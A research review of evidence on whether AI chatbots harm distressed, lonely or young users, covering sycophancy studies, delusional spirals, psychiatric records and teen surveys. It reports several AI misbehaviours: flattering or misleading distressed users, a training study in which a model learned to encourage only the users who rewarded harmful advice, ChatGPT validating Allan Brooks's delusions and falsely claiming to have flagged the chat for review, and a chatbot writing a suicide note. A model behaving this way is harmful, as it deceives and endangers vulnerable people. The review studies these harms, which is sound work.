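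## Do assistants agree more with users who are distressed or attached to them?

In the experiments on flattery, the researchers set how agreeable each person's assistant would be. In ordinary use, agreement also depends on the user, because a model's reply reflects what the person writes and anything the assistant has stored about them. Distressed or attached users could therefore be exposed to more unwarranted agreement than others, whether or not they are also more susceptible to it.

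### Guessing what the user wants

Someone who asks "did I mess up?" may want comfort or an honest opinion, and the model has to infer which. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe what a user was probably looking for. When the user wanted personal advice, the most common two-word phrase in these descriptions was "seeking validation". For Reddit posts about conflicts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 27% of those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For a general sample of chatbot conversations, most of the common phrases were about creative writing.

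The researchers then tested whether such guesses affect replies. They looked for a direction v in a model's internal state h that tracked each guess, such as how much the user wanted emotional support. They added αv to h while the model was writing, where a positive α strengthens the guess and a negative α weakens it. The model gave more emotional validation and vaguer replies when they strengthened the guesses that a user wanted support or was in the right, and less validation when they strengthened the guess that the user wanted information or practical help.

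Steering changed other kinds of sycophancy much less. It had a small effect on whether replies accepted a user's flawed premises, and weak, inconsistent effects on factual errors. Distressed users may therefore get more comfort through this mechanism without getting much more bad advice. The extra comfort would not count as sycophancy under the narrower definition.

The guess is also often right. Cheng and colleagues argue that models copy the habits of human conversation, although people expect more objectivity from AI. In their survey, 68% of answers about the Reddit posts said the writer mainly wanted reassurance or comfort. When people imagined putting the same questions to an AI, the figure was 54%. The two groups answered slightly different questions, because the first was asked what the writer wanted and the second what they would expect to get.

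In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 228 people described a personal situation and rated the support they would want, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They valued emotional support 0.77 standard deviations more when it came from a person, but valued information about equally from both. Many people may therefore get reassurance from an assistant that they would rather have from a friend. That may not be true of isolated people, who have fewer friends to get it from.

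### Sadness and closeness

The most direct evidence on distress comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the published version of the warmth-training study described earlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher added short personal remarks, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately," to factual and medical questions. The table shows how much warmth training raised the models' error rate in each case.

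| What the user added to the question | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warm models made more errors than the original models, and this gap was about 60% larger when users expressed sadness. Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no detectable difference, and deference made the gap smaller. On this evidence, warm models serve distressed users worse, but not attached users. The result for attachment is weak, though, because a single remark about feeling close to the model is a poor substitute for months of nightly conversation.

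The figure for sadness also doesn't really measure agreement. Those users had not stated a belief, so the warmer models were just giving them worse answers. When users did state a false belief, adding an emotion increased warmth's effect on error rates by only about one point on average, although the researchers report that the effect was strongest for sadness. Warm models seem to go along with false beliefs fairly readily whether or not the user is upset.

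These figures measure what warmth training adds, not how an ordinary assistant treats sad users, so they are most relevant to companion apps and other products whose developers train for warmth. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it to be, had smaller and less consistent effects.

### Assertions and questions

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie et al., 2025) points out that an assistant usually becomes sycophantic only after the user has stated an opinion or feeling, so people who assert more give it more to agree with. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec et al., 2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and reworded each as statements, beliefs and convictions.

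Replies to these assertions scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy than replies to the questions. Part of that gap is almost inevitable, because a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with. Comparing the assertions with each other is more informative. Sycophancy was higher when users expressed a belief than when they made a plain statement, and slightly higher still when they said they were convinced.

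This could matter for distressed users if they tend to write "he never cared about me" instead of "did he care about me?" Dubois and colleagues did not test this, but they found less sycophancy on mental health and medical topics than on hobbies and social relationships, and suggest that developers have added more safeguards in sensitive areas. A lonely user might therefore get a more careful reply about depression than about a falling-out with a friend.

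Having a model rewrite the user's assertion as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. A developer could do this for all users, without working out who is upset.

### Memory

Many assistants now store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which commenters had judged the writer to be at fault. The table shows how often the models failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong, and how that rate changed when the models also had a student's chat history or a short profile drawn from it.

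| Model | Without context | Change with chat history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which may explain part of their effect. The students' gender and politics made no detectable difference. Where the researchers measured how well a model understood a student's personality, that made no detectable difference either. Memory therefore seems to have made some models more agreeable with users in general. But 38 students are too few to rule out moderate differences between users, and the researchers did not compare lonely students with others.

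The models' explanations of political issues did depend on what users had revealed about themselves. Students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their own views. Ratings were higher when the model could infer those views very accurately than when it could not infer them at all, by about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini. People who confide more in an assistant may therefore get explanations closer to their own opinions.

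Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *PersistBench*. They paired stored memories with neutral questions that the user's beliefs should not have affected, and the median failure rate across 18 models was 97%. But they had searched for combinations that made models fail and kept those that did so most effectively. The result shows that nearly every model has this weakness, but it doesn't measure how often memory affects ordinary replies. The 7-point average rise that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with user profiles may be closer to the usual effect.

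### Pushback and long conversations

A user can also get more agreement by arguing. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what they should do. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

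Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not. Part of this difference may come from the grading, because the grader checked whether Claude held its position when challenged, and conversations without a challenge couldn't fail that check.

Anthropic partly attributes the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations to pushback, since 21% of users pushed back in them, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. That can't explain much of the gap. If pushback raises the rate of sycophancy by 9 points, 6 more conversations with pushback per 100 would raise the overall rate by only about half a point (0.06 × 9). It probably matters more that the assistant hears only one side of a quarrel. This would also affect isolated users more if they bring more of their quarrels to the assistant.

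Conversation length alone can make some models more agreeable. When Jain and colleagues filled the context with unrelated conversations containing nothing about the user, agreement rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. Someone who returns to the same conversation every night is more exposed to this effect than someone who starts a new one for each question.

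A model's guesses about the user may also change during a long conversation. Cheng and colleagues gave three models eight long transcripts from people who had developed delusions. As the conversations went on, GPT-4o and Gemini gave higher scores to guesses linked with sycophancy, such as the guess that the user wanted emotional support or company. Llama's scores fell, perhaps because it handles long texts less well.

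### Learning whom to flatter

Training can also teach a model that some users reward bad advice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Most approved of sound advice, but 2% approved of being encouraged to give in. The model learned to encourage that 2% and continued to give the others sound advice.

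This happens because the model would lose the approval of 98% of users if it encouraged everyone, but loses none if it encourages only those who like it. It can do this as long as some clue distinguishes the two groups. In the main experiment, the descriptions of the 2% implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that clue.

Tests that average over users can easily miss behavior aimed at so few of them. In the study, standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the trained model from the original. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the behavior, even when they made up three quarters of the data.

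Later evidence supports parts of this account. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests that ratings from real users can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product, but OpenAI described sycophancy toward users in general. The political explanations in the study of students show that models can adjust their replies to what they infer about a person, but not that they learned to do this from user ratings. Neither case shows a commercial assistant singling out dependent users.

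### Simulated users and model judges

Williams and colleagues used simulated users to show that targeting can emerge, but not how likely it is in practice. They decided in advance which users would reward harmful advice and gave the model reliable clues to identify them. Real users give less consistent ratings, and a lonely person won't necessarily approve of bad advice. The researchers reasonably reply that the risk exists even if only a small minority of users approve of it.

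Language models also did most of the grading in these studies. The judge in the study of students matched the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of replies. Random grading errors mostly make differences between groups look smaller. A judge that counted sympathy as agreement would be a more serious problem. Distressed users are likely to get more sympathetic replies, so the judge would rate those replies as more sycophantic even if the advice was the same.

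Ibrahim and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their questions had right answers, and they checked the judge against human ratings. The other studies are more exposed to it. Dubois and colleagues used two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were also two of the three models they tested. The judges differed considerably in how strictly they scored, but the effects of wording remained after the researchers allowed for this. Anthropic used one Claude model to grade others and checked only a small subset by hand.

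### Newer models

Newer models seem to agree less overall. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored well below GPT-4o in the experiments on wording, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of memory-induced sycophancy of the 18 models in *PersistBench*. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on made-up relationship conversations in which users pushed back, then had the model continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, although other changes between the two versions may have helped.

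A lower average does not show that distressed users now get the same treatment as everyone else. The warmth study tested GPT-4o and older open models, and the tests of newer models compared topics, wording and memory, not the user's mood. Developers could easily check this by adding a sentence about sadness or loneliness to questions with known answers and seeing whether the model makes more mistakes.

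## Who is at risk of delusion, self-harm or suicide?

The most serious harms that people attribute to chatbots are psychosis, mania, self-harm and suicide. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, which are false beliefs that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. Mania, a period of abnormally high mood and energy, can also bring delusions. Most adults in the cases that doctors have described had a psychiatric history or another known risk factor, and many were near the start of a psychotic illness. Loneliness may also matter, but researchers have rarely measured it in these cases.

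### Why trials say little

Suppose that using an assistant doubled the yearly risk of a psychotic episode, from 1 to 2 in 10,000. If 1,000 people joined a year-long trial and half of them used the assistant, researchers would expect 0.1 cases among the users and 0.05 among the rest. They would have an 86% chance of seeing no cases in either group.

A trial without cases would not be very reassuring either. If the annual risk among users were 60 in 10,000, a group of 500 would still have about a 5% chance of having no cases in a year.

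A trial would need about 470,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. To show that the extra risk fell mainly on isolated people, it would need nearly two million, if they made up half the sample and their risk rose three times as much as other people's.

Real trials have been far smaller and shorter. The four-week trial of 981 ChatGPT users described earlier adds up to about 75 years of use. At an annual risk of 2 in 10,000, that would produce 0.015 cases. Researchers also usually exclude people who are suicidal or psychotic, for good ethical reasons, so a larger trial with the same rule would still leave out the people most likely to come to harm.

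### How common the warning signs are

Most of the evidence therefore comes from counting cases and warning signs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis in a given week. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude.

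Two other teams searched psychiatric records. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Rate per 10,000 | Denominator |
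|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 7 | ChatGPT users active in a week |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 15 | ChatGPT users active in a week |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 15 | ChatGPT users active in a week |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of severe vulnerability | about 33 | Claude conversations |
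| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | under 10 | Claude conversations |
| Aarhus University | Chatbot use that may have worsened a mental illness (38 patients) | 7 | 53,974 psychiatric patients, September 2022 to June 2025 |
| Bergson and colleagues | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis (28 patients) | 1.3 | 215,712 patients in mental health care, December 2022 to April 2026 |

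OpenAI's figures cover everyone who shows signs of crisis, whatever the cause, while the hospital figures cover only patients whose notes link their symptoms to a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues say their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania, but the similarity means little, because their figure covers patients over more than three years and OpenAI's cover users and messages in ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

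MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), an NPR report, applies OpenAI's 0.15% estimate to 900 million weekly users and calculates that 1.35 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's estimates date from October 2025, and the company warns that small changes in measurement could alter them considerably. Its system flags some people wrongly and misses others, and some users appear in more than one category.

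None of this shows that chatbot users are in crisis more often than other people. To find out, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who do not use chatbots.

Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring what the assistant did. In some conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". Sharma and colleagues also looked for "amplifying factors" in the user, including vulnerability and "authority projection", where someone treats the assistant as a master or guru and asks its permission for basic decisions. The potential for harm mostly rose as these factors became more severe.

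That could mean that vulnerable users are more susceptible. But they may also bring more distorted beliefs to the conversation for Claude to agree with. The ratings describe how a conversation could affect someone's beliefs, not how it did. Counting conversations rather than people is also a problem, because one person who starts ten conversations during a crisis counts ten times.

### What psychiatric records show

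Østergaard's group searched clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Of the 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have done harm, 11 had delusions and six had problems with suicidality or self-harm. Østergaard calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could only find what staff had written down. That is probably right, but the 38 may also include patients who would have got worse without a chatbot.

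At Vanderbilt, the researchers sorted their 28 cases by the part the chatbot seemed to play. In 18 it amplified symptoms that the patient already had, and in six it became the object of the delusion. In only three did it seem to bring on symptoms in someone who had been healthy. (One case fitted none of the categories.)

Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychotic disorders whose notes mentioned harmless uses of AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. This is plausible, because suspicions that are still forming may be easier to strengthen or weaken. But doctors may also ask more about possible triggers during a first episode, which would make chatbots appear more often in those patients' notes.

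People who have a first episode of psychosis may already have had other mental health problems. Twenty-four of the 28 patients had a history of outpatient treatment, so at least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients did.

Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model best known for sycophancy. But chatbot use and doctors' awareness of it also grew over that period, so the timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular caused the cases.

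Both hospital rates may greatly understate the risk to patients who use chatbots, because the denominators include patients who never used one. If one Vanderbilt patient in ten used a chatbot, the rate among users would be 13 in 10,000 instead of 1.3. Nobody knows the real share, because staff did not ask every patient about chatbot use.

Reports from individual clinicians describe cases in more detail but don't provide a usable rate. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, summarizes what more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the New York Times, mostly about bad experiences. A Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Those seven may be among the 28, so adding reports together could count the same people twice.

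### Inside delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a user's false belief and the chatbot's affirmation of it reinforce each other over a long exchange. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many of them came from a support group, and one had died by suicide.

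About half the logs included grand scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. The researchers report signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, but they count summarizing what the user said as one of those signs, and a summary need not involve unwarranted agreement.

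Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of these messages and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. Because these percentages count messages rather than people, a few users in repeated crisis could account for much of the result.

Moore and colleagues also found that a conversation tended to go on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to express romantic interest.

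The logs are the best available record of how these conversations go, but they cannot show who is at risk. The researchers selected people who had come to harm and left out logs without signs of delusion. They had no official diagnoses of the participants, only four of whom gave their age and gender. The researchers suggest that social isolation may help delusions take hold, but they did not measure users' offline relationships.

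### Allan Brooks and Sophie Rottenberg

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a man named Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analyzed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words over nearly a month. The chatbot urged Brooks to warn government agencies. When he finally wanted to report the chatbot to OpenAI, it falsely told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review.

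The transcripts show ChatGPT reinforcing Brooks's false beliefs, but not why he accepted claims that many other users would have dismissed. Adler examines how the chatbot and OpenAI's support staff behaved, not Brooks's medical history, so his analysis cannot show whether Brooks was vulnerable beforehand.

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) warn in *You're Not Crazy* that people who appear healthy in news reports may have had risk factors that only a careful clinical history would reveal, such as lost sleep, drug use or a mild, undiagnosed disorder. But Brooks may not have been ill, since he did eventually change his mind and a chatbot can convince people of false things without making them psychotic.

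More is known about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. According to MPR News, she had anxiety and trouble sleeping the previous fall, and by Thanksgiving she was describing herself as depressed. She had moved in with her parents, who helped her find doctors and a therapist, and she was very close to her best friend. None of these people knew how bad things were, and her therapist did not know she was suicidal.

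She had confided in ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry. It advised her to seek professional help, make a safety plan and contact 988, the US crisis line. It is unclear whether she followed this advice. ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one.

Sophie Rottenberg was plainly ill, but we can't tell from the chat log whether the chatbot changed the outcome. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without it Sophie would have confided in someone and might still be alive. If Reiley is right, the chatbot displaced a conversation that might have saved Sophie's life. But Sophie may have been too ashamed to tell another person, in which case she could confide only in the chatbot. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log, says that ChatGPT never explored why Sophie wouldn't tell her therapist. Asking about this might have helped,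 even if the chatbot didn't cause her silence.

Her case is also a reason to be wary of using isolation to identify people at risk, because she might have looked well connected on a questionnaire about friends and relatives.

### Cause, aggravation or coincidence

A chatbot could cause a psychotic episode in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It could also worsen an existing illness, or bring one on sooner than it would otherwise have appeared. Or the illness could lead the person to use the chatbot, without the chatbot affecting the illness. In that case, the person has a high baseline risk and high exposure, but is not especially susceptible to the chatbot's effects.

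Many alarming cases would occur even if chatbots did not cause psychosis. Suppose that 3 in 10,000 adults have a first psychotic episode each year, whether or not they use chatbots. Then about 39,000 of the roughly 130 million American adults who use chatbots would have one each year, and many would probably talk to a chatbot about their delusions.

The case that Pierre and colleagues describe shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. A 26-year-old woman with depression, anxiety and ADHD, who took a prescription stimulant, began using GPT-4o after going 36 hours without sleep. She hoped to find a digital version of her dead brother. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him but also told her that she was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, where her delusions resolved with medication.

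Her delusions returned three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant, lost sleep while traveling and gone back to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5. She found the newer model "much harder to manipulate", and it did little to encourage the delusions. The chat logs from before her first admission suggest that the chatbot helped to form her delusions, but the relapse suggests that she could become psychotic without much agreement from it.

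In other cases the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who was already being treated for psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with an AI. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose manic episode was caused by drugs. The chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. A chatbot that gives someone a reason to refuse treatment can do serious harm even if it didn't cause the illness.

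Aggravation seems the most likely explanation for many of the published cases. It fits the Vanderbilt classification and what psychiatrists already know about triggers. In Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, the head of its psychiatry department says that psychosis can often start when an event such as a breakup or first use of a strong drug affects someone with an underlying vulnerability. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a chatbot's sycophancy could interact with existing vulnerability in a similar way.

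Although a causal link is plausible, *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Østergaard agrees that causation is hard to prove, but thinks doctors know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is a sensible precaution, given how much harm a psychotic or manic episode can do.

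### People whom chatbots have helped

The Boston Globe (2025) describes Lonnie DiNello, a 48-year-old woman from Connecticut. By December 2024 she had been severely depressed for months and avoided contacting friends because she worried about overwhelming them. She turned to ChatGPT, and the newspaper reports that her AI companions changed her life.

DiNello and Rottenberg both kept their distress from people close to them. DiNello recovered and Rottenberg died, but either outcome might have happened anyway, so neither case alone is strong evidence of cause.

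Besides the 38 patients whose chatbot use may have done harm, the Danish records include 32 who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness. These counts don't show whether chatbots do more harm than good overall, because staff may be more likely to record a problem than a benefit, and a suicide that a chatbot helps to prevent leaves no obvious trace in the records.

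Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial of a therapy chatbot in American adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, though not in people in acute crisis. People who used the chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. But a waiting list is a weak comparison, and a chatbot built for therapy may behave quite differently from ChatGPT. Østergaard says he is "not impressed by the trials conducted so far".

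### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

National health registers could show whether psychosis is becoming more common. If chatbots make many healthy people ill, first diagnoses should rise as chatbot use spreads. If they mostly cause illness to start earlier in people who would have developed it anyway, first diagnoses should rise and then fall. If people who are already ill simply turn to chatbots, first diagnoses should not change. But a small effect would be hard to distinguish from other trends, such as changes in drug use.

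Chat logs could show whether a patient's symptoms began before heavy chatbot use. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. Even with these records, the order of events can be ambiguous. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the changes that may precede a crisis. Both could be effects of talking to a chatbot all night or early signs of the illness.

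Researchers would therefore also need logs from similar people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. If psychiatrists routinely asked patients about AI use, as Bergson and colleagues recommend, researchers would at least know how many patients use AI, which they need to calculate how often harm occurs.

AI companies could run the most informative test. OpenAI says that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. If a company gave such an update to a randomly chosen half of its users a few weeks before the rest, any difference in later crises between the two groups would be due to the update. The sample would be large enough, because 900 million people using ChatGPT for one week amounts to about 17 million years of use.

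Measuring the crises would be harder, because people might confide less in a model that agreed with them less. Counting signs of crisis in conversations could then make the model look safer than it was. Hospital records would be a better measure, for users who agreed to share them. To learn whether isolated people are more susceptible, the researchers would also have to ask users before the update about their friends and family, including whether they had anyone they would tell if they were suicidal.

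## Does a user's age change the risk?

Most special rules for chatbot users depend on age, which is easier to define than loneliness. Few people object to protecting children more than adults. But there is little direct evidence that the same chatbot harms a 15-year-old more than a 35-year-old. The evidence on use is clearer, and surveys show that minors turn to chatbots for support less than young adults do.

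### Use among teenagers and young adults

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. Sixty-four percent used chatbots, mostly for information, schoolwork or fun. Sixteen percent had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites another national survey, in which 18% of teenagers used AI for personal and relational support.

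Moore, Kelly and Dvir (2026), in *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support*, cite a much higher and widely quoted figure from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, that 72% of teenagers have interacted with AI companions. But Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, note that this kind of estimate uses a broad definition, which counts ChatGPT as a companion if a teenager talks to it about their day, so the figure doesn't mean that 72% of teenagers have an AI friend.

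McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% in an earlier survey. Some of the rise may come from a change in the question's wording. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the newer question as covering people who felt "sad, angry, nervous or stressed", while the earlier survey's definition did not mention stress.

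Among young people, asking chatbots for mental health advice becomes much more common with age. In the earlier survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* (2025), 27 of 433 respondents aged 12 to 14 (6%) had done so, compared with 53 of 475 aged 15 to 17 (11%) and 32 of 147 aged 18 to 21 (22%). In the newer survey, the odds of having done so were 3.65 times as high at 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14. If 10% of the youngest group had asked for advice, for example, about 29% of the oldest would have. In Pew's surveys, 12% of teenagers and 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support. A rule that protects only users under 18 would therefore leave out the age group in these surveys most likely to use chatbots this way.

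Young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health were more likely to ask chatbots for advice (odds ratio 1.89). Those already at higher risk therefore tend to be more exposed to chatbots' advice, though these users were at least in contact with a doctor. Of the young people who had asked a chatbot, 63% had told nobody and 92% called the advice at least somewhat helpful, but RAND cautions that chatbots' flattery may have influenced these ratings.

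### Reasons to expect greater susceptibility

Kim and colleagues suggest that young adolescents might be more susceptible because they are still learning to judge what others think and feel, are very sensitive to how their peers see them, and know less about how AI works. Some children under 15 have described chatbots as friends similar to their human ones. A child who half believes that a chatbot cares about them may give more weight to what it says about a quarrel.

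There are also reasons to expect teenagers to be less vulnerable than adults. Every day, most teenagers see parents, teachers and classmates who freely contradict them. An adult who lives alone and works from home may hear much less disagreement. About three in ten teenagers use chatbots daily, and some evidence suggests that regular users are less easily swayed by flattery, though it comes only from adults and students.

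Research on adults doesn't settle whether age changes the risk. Cheng and colleagues found no detectable difference by age in the effect of flattery. In the social media trials, the age group that seemed to gain most from leaving differed between Instagram and Facebook, so the effect of age may depend on the product.

### Adolescents and their parents

Kim and colleagues compared adolescents with adults directly, though they did not measure the effects of using a chatbot. In their study, 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and one parent of each read two conversations in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot writes as a friend would, telling the student that it cares and has "got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it is kind but reminds the student that AI has no feelings. Both chatbots encourage the student to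 talk to the group, so the experiment tested warmth rather than agreement.

Of the adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the friendlier chatbot and 14% the more transparent one. For parents, the figures were 53% and 29%. The gap might mean that adolescents find warmth more attractive than adults do, but the paper is inconsistent about whether parents were choosing for themselves or for their child. If they were choosing for their child, the gap may only show that parents are more cautious on a child's behalf.

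The adolescents felt closer to the friendlier chatbot, by 0.79 points on a five-point scale, and trusted it slightly more. They also rated it more helpful on average (4.29 versus 3.88), a wider gap than for trust. The researchers conclude that the two chatbots seemed similarly helpful, because this difference was not significant in their statistical model (p = .08), but a simple comparison of the averages would have been clearly significant. A safeguard that made chatbots less friendly to children might therefore also make them seem less useful.

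Parents also rated both chatbots, but the paper analyzes only the adolescents' ratings. Comparing the two groups' ratings would show whether friendly language makes a chatbot seem closer and more trustworthy to a 12-year-old than to a 40-year-old. Among the adolescents, younger ones trusted the friendlier chatbot slightly more than older ones did. They also found the transparent chatbot more likable and helpful than older ones did, so they may think better of chatbots in general.

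To learn whether the harm differs by age, researchers would have to randomly assign both adolescents and adults to either an agreeable or a neutral version of the same chatbot. Like a trial with isolated users, this would probably need thousands of participants.

### Which young people want a chatbot's company

Age may matter less than a young person's circumstances. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adolescents who preferred the friendlier chatbot had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one, by about half a standard deviation. They were also more anxious. The pattern was weaker on the "social isolation" questionnaire, which mostly measured loneliness, and no two groups differed significantly on it. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot, so all these comparisons are rough.

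Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt found something similar among 1,599 Danish high school students. *Do chatbots fill a social void?* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 234 students said they had had a friend-like conversation with a chatbot in the past month, but most of these conversations were practical. Only 39 students, or 2.4%, had used a chatbot for company or emotional support. These students were lonelier and felt less supported than the others, and were more likely to start these conversations when they felt lonely or low.

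Both studies suggest that unhappy young people are more exposed, as the social compensation hypothesis predicts, but neither shows that chatbots made them unhappy. The Danish researchers questioned students only once, and students interested in chatbots may have been more willing to take part.

A German survey of nearly 3,300 people aged 18 to 74 comes closer to testing whether age changes the risk. Bükow (2025), in *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered*, reports that people who regularly chatted with AI about everyday life often felt lonelier than those who did not, especially among men and young people. Chatbots might have a worse effect on young people, or lonely young people might be more likely to turn to a chatbot than lonely older people, who may never have used one. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it included no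 minors.

Experiments with students can at least show how chatbots affect people just past their teens. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which texting with another person relieved first-year university students' loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did. The chatbot seemed to ease negative moods, and the researchers stress that they did not find it harmful. Li, one of the researchers, suggests that texting with a person helps partly because it lets students care for someone else, which a chatbot does not. A chatbot may therefore be worse for a lonely teenager than talking with schoolmates, without being harmful in itself.

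### The Setzer and Raine cases

Two deaths have shaped much of the public debate about teenagers and chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. A judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

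The company later reached a mediated settlement with the family before its bankruptcy, according to KPRC AM 950's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026), so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the chief executive attributed the company's financial problems partly to legal and regulatory pressure.

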